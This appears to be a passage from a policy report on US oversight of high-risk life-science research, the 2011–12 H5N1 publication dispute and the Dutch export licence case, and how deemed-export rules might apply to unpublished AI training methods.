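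Most of this system was not yet in place in the autumn of 2026. The board was due within 90 days. One part of the policy gave agencies 120 days to issue guidance to institutions, and another gave them 180, which would be January 2027. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gave mid-November as the policy's expected start. In early September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed the agency's own requirements as pending. News coverage up to early December showed no clear sign of guidance or a working board, although a smaller agency could have published its rules without attracting attention.

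NIH released a draft biosafety policy for comment in August, but it covers the safe handling of biohazards and would not supply the missing rules on gain-of-function research.

### What the reviews caught

By early 2023, five years after HHS adopted the 2017 framework, the department's committee had reviewed only three projects under it. Scientists may have proposed few of the kind of experiment it covers, or NIH staff may have failed to refer them.

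The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, thought the second explanation was possible. In *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), it found that HHS had never set a standard for when researchers could "reasonably anticipate" creating an enhanced pathogen. Funding staff had to interpret the phrase themselves, so GAO could not tell how many projects they should have referred. GAO recommended that HHS write a standard.

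Outsiders have had trouble checking the decisions because so little about them is public. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a longtime critic of the government's approach, gave the 2024 policy an A minus for being clearer and more specific than its predecessors, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024). But he was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about risky projects.

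After the 2025 order, officials targeted a much wider range of research. NIH suspended 40 projects it had identified as possible dangerous gain-of-function research. About half involved tuberculosis, 虎嗅网 reports, although the disease spreads slowly and can be treated with antibiotics. Scientists were also puzzled that NIH suspended projects studying the antibodies people make against deadly viruses, since these did not use pathogens directly. NIH later paused at least several more projects.

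NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice issued on July 28, keeps all these projects paused until the agency's requirements and the review board exist. Some had already been waiting about a year. A 90-day review is a modest burden for a scientist, but a pause with no end date can make a laboratory lose its staff. What has happened to the projects is also little evidence of how well the new system works, since no independent board has yet reviewed them.

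The 2017 committee's three reviews in five years are not directly comparable to the 40 suspensions in one year under the 2025 order, because the committee looked at pathogens that might cause a pandemic and the order covered a much broader range of harm. The jump seems more likely to reflect this change of definition than a sudden rise in dangerous research.

### Lists or broad definitions

A list of agents makes it easy to decide whether the rules might apply. A scientist can look up a pathogen within a minute, and a laboratory that works only with harmless organisms can ignore the rules. But a list misses anything new. Officials can't add a pathogen until they know it is dangerous, and somebody may create a dangerous one that has no name yet. Wolinetz (2024) told a Senate committee that policy seldom moves as fast as science, so oversight has to be flexible.

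The 2026 policy extends that flexibility considerably. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that the policy replaces the limited list of pathogens with a definition based on what the research might lead to. This approach is closer to the Fink report than to the DURC policies, but Fink's committee recommended review, whereas the government now uses the definition to decide what it will refuse to fund.

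Much then depends on judgements about how likely a future result is and how much harm it could do. The policy bans research with a "substantial risk" of a dangerous outcome and requires review where there is a "non-trivial likelihood" of one, but it gives no figure for either. Its examples of harm include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system and trade losses that affect farming. A bad flu season can cause such a surge, so a cautious official could apply the test to fairly ordinary pathogens.

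Lipsitch has wanted tighter control of this research for years, and he cautiously supported the 2025 order. He is less sure about the resulting policy, and told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that its implementation could "range from too permissive to too restrictive". He objects to the uncertainty, since the same wording would let officials approve a dangerous project or block a safe one.

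Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the policy is meant to discourage infectious disease research in general. She also points out that researchers often run experiments because they cannot predict the results. A list of agents would not remove this difficulty, because the DURC policies also required scientists to anticipate outcomes, but it would limit it to people working with those agents.

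The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) supports strong oversight but expects the broad categories to hamper the country's response to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research that helps detect and treat disease. He also worries that the penalties will drive scientists away from valuable work. That seems plausible. An applicant who wrongly answers "no" on the form could lose five years of funding, while a wrong "yes" brings only paperwork and delay, so sensible applicants will flag too much or choose a different subject.

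In *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, ASPR, the HHS office responsible for health emergencies, defends the new policy as one clear standard replacing several complex and subjective policies. ASPR adds that the policy is not intended to impede basic or applied research, or its publication. According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, Bhattacharya argues that some research is too risky to pursue at all, that everyone in biomedicine has to watch for risks, and that scientists, institutions and funders should answer for what they report.

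The 2024 policy had a list, but the people who would have had to apply it still found it hard to understand. Gillum and colleagues held a two-day workshop in October 2024 with 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers. The participants supported the policy's aims but complained about undefined terms and missing guidance. Some said that people in their position "literally don't know how to apply this". Participants also expected two institutions to read the same rule differently. The organisers had invited them through professional networks, and the policy was not yet in force, so the workshop shows the problems that experienced staff expected rather than problems that had occurred.

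Still, the 2026 policy is better described as "one standard" than as "clear". It keeps most of the wording of the 2025 order, under which officials suspended work on tuberculosis. Unless the guidance gives examples of research that falls inside and outside the definition, reviewers have little reason to read it more narrowly than in 2025.

Even with a clear definition, review would depend on scientists flagging their own projects. Gillum and colleagues cite research that found high-status scientists often resisted safety requirements, and other work that found local hierarchies and relationships determined whether compliance was real or only on paper. The audits of "no" answers may help if the board has enough staff to do them.

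### Where federal money stops

Agencies enforce all these policies through grants. An agency that pays for an experiment can set conditions without a new law, and most American universities cannot afford to lose federal research money. This is convenient because officials already read the proposals. The threat of losing federal money matters much less to a company or a rich donor paying for its own research.

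In 2022 researchers at Boston University drew public criticism for an experiment on the virus that causes COVID-19. The university replied that the study fell outside the federal rules because the government had not funded it, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*. The 2024 policy left this gap open. In a New York Times opinion piece that the Harvard school summarised, supporters of the policy asked Congress to apply its rules on pandemic pathogens to everyone, regardless of who funds the research.

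Under the 2026 policy, an institution that takes any federal life-science money has to check all its life-science research, including privately funded projects. Each year it must report any dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function work to its main federal funder. These reports give the government more information, but the funding ban does not apply to privately funded projects.

Institutions without federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to set up similar reviews, though failing to do so may count against them if they apply for federal funding later. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping all such research would take additional legislation, and an interagency group will look into the options. The May 2025 order had already called for a strategy on research done without federal funding.

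The Federal Select Agent Program is legally binding. Anyone in the United States who possesses certain dangerous pathogens or toxins must register and meet security rules, whoever funds the work. But the programme covers only the pathogens and toxins on its list, a limitation that the 2026 policy was meant to remove.

Stricter grant conditions could also push research to places with weaker oversight, at home or abroad, as participants in the workshop feared. The 2026 policy bars federal money for life-science research in countries of concern and allows it in other foreign countries only if the funding agency finds the institution's oversight adequate. These limits cover only federal money, so a foreign government can fund the same experiment itself.

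Work done entirely on a computer is also largely outside the ban. Researchers may build biological models and software and use them to design new forms of biological agents, unless the project involves a country, institution or person of concern. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make a dangerous design in the laboratory. OSTP will convene a group to monitor how AI and biology develop together, but a scientist who only wants to publish a design does not need the new board's approval.

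## Reviewing a finished paper: the H5N1 case

In 2011 two research groups submitted papers to journals on making a bird flu virus spread between mammals, and the US government tried to keep part of the results from the public. The experiments were over, so officials could only influence who read about them. The NSABB, the government's advisory board, first recommended publishing both papers without key details. Four months later it recommended publishing both in full, partly because nobody had found a way to share the details with only some readers.

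### Two papers and two votes

The H5N1 virus spreads easily among birds but rarely infects people. By May 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed 604 human cases and 357 deaths. The true death rate may be lower, since infected people who never saw a doctor were not counted. Nearly all the patients had caught the virus from poultry, and scientists did not know whether it could ever pass easily from person to person.

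NIH paid two groups to investigate, one led by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the other by Ron Fouchier at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam. Both groups produced viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which influenza researchers often use as a stand-in for humans. Kawaoka submitted his paper to Nature, a British journal, and Fouchier sent his to Science, an American one. Gottron and Shea (2012), in *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, a report for the US Congress, point out that each manuscript went to a publisher outside the country where the group did its experiments. This later brought export law into the dispute.

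In 2006 an NIH panel named this kind of experiment a priority. Panel member Robert Webster recalled that the panel paid close attention to laboratory safety but that concerns about misuse "didn't really surface", according to *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, Scientific American's reprint of a May 2012 Nature feature. NIH did not realise that the results were dual-use until the researchers submitted their manuscripts.

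Eight NSABB members received the papers on October 12, 2011, with instructions to destroy them after review. The rest of the board soon joined in, and over five and a half weeks the members exchanged hundreds of emails and spent more than 24 hours on conference calls. On November 21 they recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but redact the methods and data needed to repeat the work. Only approved scientists and health officials would get the redacted material. The board had never before recommended restricting a paper. In 2005 it had approved two papers on the reconstruction of the 1918 pandemic virus.

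HHS accepted the advice and announced it on December 20. Neither the department nor the board could enforce it, and HHS had failed with a similar request in 2005, when a journal went ahead with a paper on poisoning the milk supply. This time both journals agreed to wait. Holtcamp (2012) reports in *One Study, Two Paths* that Science agreed on condition that there be a "written, transparent plan" for giving the missing details to every responsible scientist who asked for them.

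On January 20, 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause in experiments that could make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals. US agencies applied the pause to work they carried out or funded. The researchers wanted time for an international discussion, and the pause lasted a year, according to Epstein's *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (2025). The pause kept new results from adding to the problem, but the two finished papers still needed a decision.

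WHO brought 22 people to Geneva on February 16 and 17 to read the full and redacted versions under tight security. Its report on the meeting appears in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). The group agreed that redaction was "not viable" for these papers and preferred to publish them in full after WHO and others had explained the work to the public and reviewed its safety. Most attendees were academic influenza researchers, so they were better placed to judge the scientific value of the details than the chance that someone would misuse them. They also heard that the viruses did not necessarily kill the ferrets, which had not been clear to everyone.

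Nature's editors took the same side a few days later. They argued that withholding the papers seemed to threaten human health more than publishing them would threaten security, according to CIDRAP's *Nature calls for publishing full H5N1 studies, pending safety review* (2012). Bruce Alberts, the editor of Science, also supported the Geneva group, but *US journal editor backs change to bird flu policy* (2012) quoted him as saying, "The supreme court of decision-making on these things should not be me."

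NIH asked the NSABB to review the papers again. The board met on March 29 and 30, spent two hours reading the revised manuscripts in silence, questioned both authors and received a classified security briefing. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12–6 vote to publish the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications.

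The majority concluded that neither revised paper would help anyone do harm in the near term. They thought the details might help health officials watch for dangerous strains, and that withholding them could damage international cooperation on influenza. The six dissenters called Fouchier's paper "immediately and directly enabling" and doubted that health officials could use its data soon. Even the majority wanted the published version to leave out any further information that would help someone make a highly lethal virus that can spread through the air between mammals.

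Some of the dissenters also objected to how the meeting had gone. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, said he had too little time to assess new data that had not been peer reviewed. Michael Osterholm, a public health researcher at the University of Minnesota, wrote to NIH that the presentations had favoured publication, and that Fouchier had described another result that would soon present the board with the same problem. *No attempt to steer biosecurity board's decision on bird flu studies* (CityNews, 2012) reported that NIH rejected the complaints and denied steering the decision.

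NIH had a conflict of interest because it managed the board, had paid for both studies and funded research by some of the board's members. Michael Imperiale, a University of Michigan virologist on the board, told Nature that the risk of offending his funder had crossed his mind, but said he followed his conscience in voting for publication.

HHS accepted the new advice on April 20. Nature published Kawaoka's paper on May 2 and Science published Fouchier's on June 22, after a further dispute with the Dutch government.

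### Why redaction failed

In December 2011 officials promised a secure system for sharing the missing details, but they had not built one. John Steinbruner, a security scholar at the University of Maryland, had worked through a similar scenario about five years earlier and concluded that the government would need such a system, according to Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*. Someone would have to store the details, decide who qualified to see them, and punish anyone who passed them on. The rules would also have to cover later papers that built on those details. Ken Berns, another board member, told Holtcamp that "no agency was willing to take it on".

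Export law made the review harder. Basic research is exempt only while researchers share their results openly, so an agreement to limit access removes the exemption. GBH's *Bird Flu Studies Mired in Export Control Law Limbo* (2012) reports that once both groups had reluctantly accepted redaction, they could no longer discuss the details freely with colleagues abroad. The US and Dutch governments had to issue special licences before foreign experts at the March meeting could read the papers. Those experts received printed copies and had to return them.

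Freedom-of-information laws, which let the public demand government documents, were another obstacle because a foreign health ministry that received the secret details might have had to release them. NIH director Francis Collins told the board in March that these laws and the export rules made it impossible to quickly set up a system for sharing the details selectively.

Withholding the findings also posed a diplomatic problem. In 2011, after years of negotiation, WHO's member states had agreed that countries would share samples of dangerous influenza viruses and receive a share of the benefits from research on them. Officials in Indonesia and other countries with H5N1 outbreaks could reasonably ask why they should send samples if the US government might then keep the findings from them. If a country stopped sharing samples, everyone would have less warning of a natural pandemic.

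Secrecy would also have come late. Fouchier had described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011, a month before the board saw the papers. Journal reviewers, board members and officials then read them in full. The Geneva group thought knowledgeable scientists could work out what a redacted version left out, because the experiments used familiar techniques. Redaction would therefore have done least to stop the people most able to repeat the work, though it might still have hindered someone with less training.

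In November the board could recommend a middle course, but because of these obstacles it had to choose between full publication and none by March. The reversal is therefore weak evidence that its members had come to see redaction as a bad idea. Paul Keim, the board's acting chair, and several colleagues still said afterwards that controlled access would have been best. In its March report, the board again urged the government to build a system for controlled access, and the dissenters agreed.

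With more time, the government might have set up a system for sharing the redacted details with selected readers. Gottron and Shea note that federal agencies already kept restricted databases and vetted researchers who handled the most dangerous pathogens. Alberts supported an international access system for future papers. But Nature's editors decided never again to consider redacting key details or limiting a paper to selected readers, so one of the two journals that had needed such a system would not have used it.

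### The Dutch export licence

The Dutch government had a legal power that the US government lacked. European Union Regulation 428/2009 required a licence to export listed dual-use items, including information about certain pathogens, but exempted basic scientific research. H5N1 was on the list, and the government decided that sending the manuscript to *Science* would be an export. Many Dutch officials wanted to block the paper outright and had no other law to use, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015).

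The government first used this power in February 2012, when it licensed a small group of experts to see the work at the Geneva meeting under strict conditions. In a March letter quoted in Discover's *Bird Flu*, the government explained that the state secretary for economic affairs would weigh health, science and safety if anyone applied for permission to publish. On March 8, committees of the Dutch House of Representatives (2012) discussed the research with him and the ministers for health and for security and justice.

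The Dutch restrictions stayed in place when the NSABB approved publication. Fouchier could not send a revised manuscript to Science, and at a meeting in London he apologised for not being able to discuss his work in detail. He told NPR, the US public radio network, that the government wanted to act before he submitted the paper because once Science had it, the journal would have a constitutional right to print it.

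Fouchier and his lawyers considered the work basic research and therefore exempt. In mid-April he said that his group would "never apply for an export permit" for a journal manuscript because that would set a precedent, according to CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*. He could have faced up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000 for sending it without a licence. He changed his mind within weeks, applied under protest and got the licence at the end of April. The Dutch government later acknowledged to parliament that he had learned of the requirement very late.

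Erasmus went to court anyway to challenge the principle. On September 20, 2013, judges in Haarlem ruled that the researchers had needed a permit, according to DutchNews' *Publishing research about disease-carrying virus needs export permit* (2013). Fouchier said he was stunned, and warned in CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* that the same reasoning would apply in every EU country and to hundreds of papers a year. He also noted that the list omitted H7N9, another bird flu virus, which had begun killing people in China that year.

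The appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the ruling on July 15, 2015, on procedural grounds. It held that there was nothing left to decide because Fouchier had applied for a licence and received it, and that the lower court should never have taken the case. The government said the outcome vindicated its approach, which is a generous reading because the annulment removed the only judgment that had endorsed the licence requirement. But the appeal court did not reject the requirement either, so a Dutch scientist with a similar paper would still have had good reason to apply.

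The licence requirement let officials veto publication, but that power depended on where the manuscript was being sent. The European Society for Virology's *ESV letter on Gain of function GOF research in Virology* (2015) noted that nobody knew whether the government would have allowed publication in a European journal. If Fouchier could have sent the paper to such a journal without needing a licence, readers outside Europe could have read it just as easily.

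American officials would have struggled to copy the Dutch approach. Kraemer and Gostin, public health and law scholars at Georgetown University, wrote in 2012 that the US Constitution gives scientific expression considerable protection and that a government restriction could face the Supreme Court's strictest test. The US government can classify research done in the United States, but that power did not extend to the Rotterdam work, even though the government had funded it.

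### The case for and against publication

Both sides accepted that an H5N1 pandemic would be a disaster and that the public should know the virus might become able to cause one. A redacted paper would have given that warning. The two sides disagreed about whether publishing the redacted details would help health officials more than it would help someone planning an attack.

The Geneva group and the NSABB majority expected officials to use the details to recognise worrying strains early and to prepare vaccines. The dissenters replied that the virus might evolve differently in nature, so the findings could distract officials from more important changes. They also thought existing surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible strain before it spread. Imperiale had voted to publish, but a few months later he still called the value for surveillance one of the most contentious points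 in the dispute (Imperiale 2012).

D. A. Henderson, who had led the campaign to eradicate smallpox, argued in Nature against publication. Henderson (2012), in *The ultimate biological threat*, compared a transmissible H5N1 that kept its natural death rate to a weapon beyond anything in science fiction. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist on the board, at first disliked the idea of redaction but supported it in November because, as he told Nature, the work looked too easy to repeat and the board did not want to hand out a recipe. Osterholm stressed that nobody could take the details back after publication.

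The argument from misuse holds only if some attacker has the skill to follow the paper and wants to start a pandemic. Gottron and Shea observed that even with the methods in hand, repeating the experiments would take further knowledge and skill. Past attackers have done better with simpler methods. In 1984 the Rajneeshee cult made 751 people ill in Oregon by contaminating salad bars with Salmonella, whereas the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo failed to obtain and spread anthrax and botulinum toxin. These cases, which Holtcamp describes, suggest that an attack based on the papers was unlikely in 2012, but a pandemic could be so much worse than either attack that even a small probability mattered.

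Other critics worried more about accidents. Richard Ebright, a microbiologist at Rutgers University, thought nobody should have done the experiments. Publication could also raise this risk, because more laboratories might try to repeat the work. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* describes this as a secondary concern of the board in its first review.

Later events have not settled the dispute. Nobody has publicly linked an attack or an outbreak to either paper, which counts somewhat against the worst fears of 2011. But an event with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year would probably not have happened by now. The benefit is also hard to measure because health officials combine many studies when they assess a strain, and nobody can tell what they would have missed without these two. The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) classed publication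 decisions as ones where people can name the possible outcomes but cannot assign them probabilities.

The evidence about accidents is better. In 2014 US government laboratories disclosed that they had mistakenly shipped live anthrax and contaminated a milder bird flu virus with H5N1. Neither incident was connected to the two papers, but both showed that well-funded laboratories make serious mistakes. That supports the critics who wanted fewer experiments like those in the papers more than it supports those who wanted to hide the results.

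HHS drew a similar conclusion about timing. In February 2013 it adopted a framework for funding experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. Epstein lists seven conditions a proposal had to meet, including that researchers would probably share the results widely. In effect, officials had to decide before funding the work whether they could accept its publication.

### What a pre-publication review needs

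The dispute suggests a checklist for anyone who wants to review sensitive papers before they appear:

1. Someone flags the project early. After the dispute NIH checked 785 projects that used listed pathogens and toxins and classed ten of them as DURC, seven of which involved influenza. A reviewer can follow ten projects from the start.
2. Editors know when to ask for help. Holtcamp cites a survey sent to 400 life-science journals, in which only 7.7% of the 155 that replied had a written policy on dual-use papers. One editor had handled such manuscripts without ever having heard the term "dual use".
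3. The reviewers understand both the science and the threat, and at least some can see classified information. They should not depend on the agency that funded the work. Keim complained that even the 2012 DURC policy did not require disinterested reviewers.
4. The reviewers find out who already has the information and how easily an expert could reconstruct it. They then weigh only what secrecy would still protect against what legitimate users would lose.
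5. A system for limited access already exists. It has an operator, a budget, rules on who qualifies, penalties for leaks and a procedure for later papers that use the withheld part.
6. Lawyers have checked export and freedom-of-information rules in every country where authors, reviewers or approved readers work. Authors learn about any licence they need before they start, so that nobody faces a criminal penalty over a finished manuscript.
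7. The journals have agreed in advance to follow the outcome, or a law obliges them to. Foreign publishers need to be part of the agreement, since an author whose paper one journal refuses can send it to another.
8. The review has a deadline and a default outcome if it runs over. Reviewers publish their reasons, including dissents, and say what new evidence would make them reconsider.

The NSABB came closest to the last of these, because it published its reasons and changed its advice when it received new information. Its first recommendation depended on limited access, but it had almost nothing in place for that.

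Even a review that met every condition would depend on the authors waiting for its outcome. Fouchier and Kawaoka held their papers back for months, but a scientist who distrusts the reviewers can post a manuscript online in minutes. In 2012, Gottron and Shea doubted that rules aimed at publishers could contain a disputed result for long.

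## Sharing unpublished work with foreign colleagues: deemed-export rules

Under US export law, a scientist may need a licence to explain a still-secret research method to a foreign colleague at the next desk, even though the scientist could generally post the same method online for anyone to read. The law treats the conversation as an export to the colleague's country, called a deemed export. Chip controls and grant conditions do not cover such conversations, so deemed-export rules are the obvious precedent for governing how AI methods pass between people. But the current rules probably do not cover most AI training methods, and US officials have chosen not to apply them to much of the technology behind advanced chips.

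### The test in five steps

The Bureau of Industry and Security runs these rules under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and its *Part 734* defines what the EAR cover. Section 734.13 contains the deemed-export rule. Under section 734.15, people can release technology or source code through speech or writing, or by letting someone inspect an item that reveals it. Sharing object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, does not count as a deemed export, so a foreign employee can use a program without a deemed-export licence as long as nobody shows her how it works.

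An employer has to answer five questions before the conversation:

1. Do the EAR cover the information? It has to be source code or "technology", which section 772.1 defines. Section 734.3 excludes published information, the results of fundamental research, material taught in university catalogue courses and the contents of published patents.
2. Would sending it to the person's country need a licence? The employer looks for the technology on the Commerce Control List (part 774) and checks the reasons for control against a chart of countries (part 738). Anything that the EAR cover but the list omits falls into a residual class called EAR99 (section 734.3(c)), which usually needs no licence.
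3. Is the recipient a foreign person? US citizens and permanent residents are not, and neither are certain protected people, such as refugees (section 772.1).
4. Which country counts? It is the one where the person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident (section 734.13(b)).
5. Does a licence exception apply? Part 740 lists the exceptions and their conditions.

Many controls on technology cover only what is "required", a word the Bureau of Industry and Security defines narrowly. In its example, a product needs a licence if it runs at 400 megahertz or faster. A manufacturer can reach 399 megahertz with techniques A, B and C, but also needs D and E to reach 400. Only D and E are "required", so the manufacturer could teach a foreign engineer A, B and C without a licence.

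Under the EAR, a Chinese citizen who becomes a permanent resident of Canada counts as Canadian, and one who gets a US green card is no longer a foreign person. Permanent residence can therefore remove the need for a licence without changing the person's ties to the country that worries the government. If someone's status is unclear, officials look at family, professional, financial and employment ties, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's guidance page *Deemed exports*. The separate US rules for military technology are stricter. They treat a release as an export to every country where the person has ever held citizenship or now holds permanent residence, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*.

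Licence exceptions mostly help people from friendly countries. One of them, Strategic Trade Authorization, lets exporters send many controlled items to allies and partners without applying for a licence each time. In December 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) proposed wording to make it explicit that this exception covers deemed exports, though it would not help an employer share controlled technology with a Chinese engineer.

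An employer without a licence exception has to apply to BIS for a licence. *BIS’ Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats* (Scott, 2024), an audit from the Commerce Department's inspector general, describes the review. A licensing officer checks the people involved, the classification and the intended use, then consults the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. A senior officer has to approve the decision. Releasing controlled technology without a licence can be punished by up to 20 years in prison.

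### Published work and fundamental research

Two of the exclusions in section 734.3 matter most to researchers, and a Cold War dispute did much to shape their modern form. Around 1980, US officials began using export law to keep Soviet-bloc scientists out of conferences and laboratories. A National Academy of Sciences panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, examined the problem in *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982). The panel accepted that the Soviet Union had acquired a great deal of American technology, but found that very little of it came from universities or open scientific exchange.

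The Corson report recommended leaving university research unrestricted unless the technology met four conditions:

- It was moving quickly from basic science to application.
- It had direct military uses, or it was dual-use and involved production techniques.
- It would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
- The United States was the only source, or the other sources were friendly countries with equally secure controls.

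Many AI methods would fail the last condition today, because Chinese laboratories develop strong methods of their own and release models built with them.

President Reagan adopted much of this approach in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189) of September 1985. The directive called for the products of fundamental research to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security required control over federally funded fundamental research, the government was supposed to classify it. The directive was meant to stop agencies from creating lighter restrictions for unclassified science, but it left existing laws, including export law, in force.

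BIS similarly defines fundamental research in section 734.8 as work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared widely, and for which the researchers have not accepted restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. The exclusion covers unfinished work if the researchers intend to publish it, so a professor can discuss early results with a foreign student. The exclusion does not cover controlled information that someone brings into the project, such as a chipmaker's confidential designs.

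Companies can also use the fundamental research exclusion, but only if their researchers are free to publish. A sponsor may still delay a paper briefly to protect a patent, or check that it does not reveal confidential information the sponsor supplied. A laboratory whose managers can block papers for competitive reasons would struggle to qualify. Once a laboratory decides to keep a result proprietary, the EAR apply.

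Section 734.7 covers published information, meaning anything available to the public without limits on passing it on, such as material posted on an open website. It also covers a manuscript sent to foreign co-authors, editors or reviewers, as long as the author intends to make it public if a journal accepts it. An American scientist would therefore not normally need the kind of licence that the Dutch government demanded for Fouchier's H5N1 paper.

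Researchers who accept limits on who may read a paper can lose both exclusions, as the H5N1 researchers discovered. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2016) rewrote the relevant definitions four years after that dispute. Research that goes through a voluntary government review now counts as intended for publication once the researchers release it in line with the review's outcome. This protects researchers whose papers pass review, but it would not help a reviewer who wanted to send withheld details to selected foreign scientists, because those details would still be restricted.

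### A Chinese engineer and an unpublished training method

Suppose an American AI laboratory employs a Chinese citizen on an H-1B work visa. Her colleagues have found a training method that cuts the compute for a new model by a third, and the company plans to keep it secret. They want to explain it to her.

The laboratory should have considered export law before she arrived. An employer petitioning for certain work visas must certify on Form I-129 whether it needs a licence to release technology to the worker, according to *Deemed Export*, guidance from the New Mexico Consortium, a research organisation that hires foreign scientists.

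The EAR cover the method because the company has no plan to publish it. The engineer is a foreign person whose country is China, but the control list probably does not include the method for China.

The closest entry seems to be 4E001, which covers technology for computers and software that are themselves on the control list. Base's *ECCN 4E001*, an unofficial guide to the list, gives national security and missile technology among the reasons for control. A better way to train a language model is not what makes a computer reach its controlled speed, so it would fail the "required" test, as SIPRI expects most general machine-learning algorithms to do. The AI Diffusion Rule created an entry specifically for AI, 4E091, but the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote it for the weights of certain closed models, not the methods used to train them.

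The answer could be different if the method included confidential details about designing or making an advanced chip, though even then the company might not need a licence. In June 2026, paragraph (a)(6)(iv) of *§ 742.6 Regional stability* in the eCFR, the government's online copy of federal regulations, still exempted deemed exports from the special licence requirements for advanced-chip technology. Morrison Foerster reported that BIS changed the requirements for chips and related technology that November, so the company would have to check the newest wording.

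The method is therefore most likely EAR99, and her colleagues can explain it to her without a licence. A company that wants certainty can ask for an official classification through the procedure in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 748*. It would still need to consider separate rules on weapons programmes and blacklisted recipients.

The same classification would usually let the company email the method to an ordinary business in China. If the engineer took it to a competitor there, she would probably break her contract and trade-secret law, but not necessarily export law, because deemed-export rules protect only what the underlying export rules already cover.

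BIS could extend the deemed-export rules to the method fairly quickly. Section 742.6(a)(8) lets it put an unlisted technology in a temporary category if the Defense and State Departments agree that the technology gives the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that foreign policy requires control. The listing lasts a year, and BIS can renew it twice, for a year each time, if the government has asked the relevant international export control group to adopt the same control. The government can also act against a single company. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) describes a June 2026 order that Anthropic cut off foreign nationals, even those inside the United States, from two of its models.

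Publicly listing a secret method would be awkward. BIS would have to describe it precisely enough for employers to recognise it, but that description might tell rivals what to look for. A vaguer one could cover work that laboratories everywhere already do.

If BIS listed the method for China, the company would need a licence before anyone explained it to the engineer, even though she has signed a confidentiality agreement. But the company could post the whole method on its website without a licence, and she could read it there. It could also send a manuscript to a co-author in Beijing without a licence if they planned to publish it.

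Deemed-export rules, like other export licensing, are better suited to keeping a lead over a rival than to preventing misuse. They can protect a method only while it is secret, and a company with a valuable method already has a commercial reason not to publish it. But if the method helped people make biological weapons, a careful company that kept it secret would need a licence to share it with foreign colleagues, while a careless one could avoid that requirement by publishing it.

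### How the rules have worked

Applicants for export licenses now wait longer, based on overall figures that combine deemed exports with shipments of goods. BIS handled nearly 38,000 applications in fiscal year 2023, took 38 days on average and approved 85%, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. In calendar year 2025, it handled about 30,500 and took 62 days.

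The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* presents the 62-day average as a good result because the legal benchmark is 90 days and a 43-day government shutdown had slowed reviews, though the average had already reached 60 days in 2024. In a July 2026 letter to the agency, the Senate Banking Committee (2026) attributed major delays partly to the Commerce Department's loss of roughly 20% of its staff, and cited reports that officials were holding some routine applications indefinitely. Averages can also hide much longer waits in particular industries. *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that technology exporters waited far longer than the official 38-day average, although its sample leaned towards semiconductor companies.

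A manufacturer can plan a shipment around a two-month wait for a licence, but an AI laboratory would find it harder to plan research around one. If every new method needed its own licence, a foreign engineer would always be about two months behind her colleagues. BIS could avoid this by licensing her for a whole field in advance, but officials would then be approving methods before anyone had invented them.

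Complaints about the system long predate these delays. The Commerce Department set up the Deemed Export Advisory Committee under Norman Augustine, a former head of the defence company Lockheed Martin. In 2007 the committee concluded that the rules no longer served their purpose well, because American laboratories depended on foreign researchers and other countries had much of the same knowledge. It wanted the government to focus on a shorter list of the most important technologies and ease the rules for trusted organisations with good security. It also recommended considering a person's birthplace, past residence and activities as well as current citizenship, but BIS still uses the most recent citizenship or permanent residence.

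Auditors have mostly criticised what happens after BIS grants a licence, or when nobody has to apply for one. *Management Alert* (Scott, 2023) summarised two decades of GAO reports. In 2002 GAO recommended that the Commerce Department monitor whether employers obeyed the security conditions in deemed-export licences, but the department still had no programme for doing so in 2011. In 2022 GAO reported that BIS had not fully assessed the risk of sensitive technology leaking through universities. A BIS official said the agency had since carried out all but one of the recommendations from 2002 and 2022, but the inspector general's office did not check this claim.

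BIS seems to follow its procedures when companies apply for licences. In his 2024 audit, Scott examined a sample of 76 approved licences for exports to China and found none that officials had granted against the rules. This is weak evidence about deemed exports in AI, because the sample covered exports to China in general and many relevant conversations never lead to an application.

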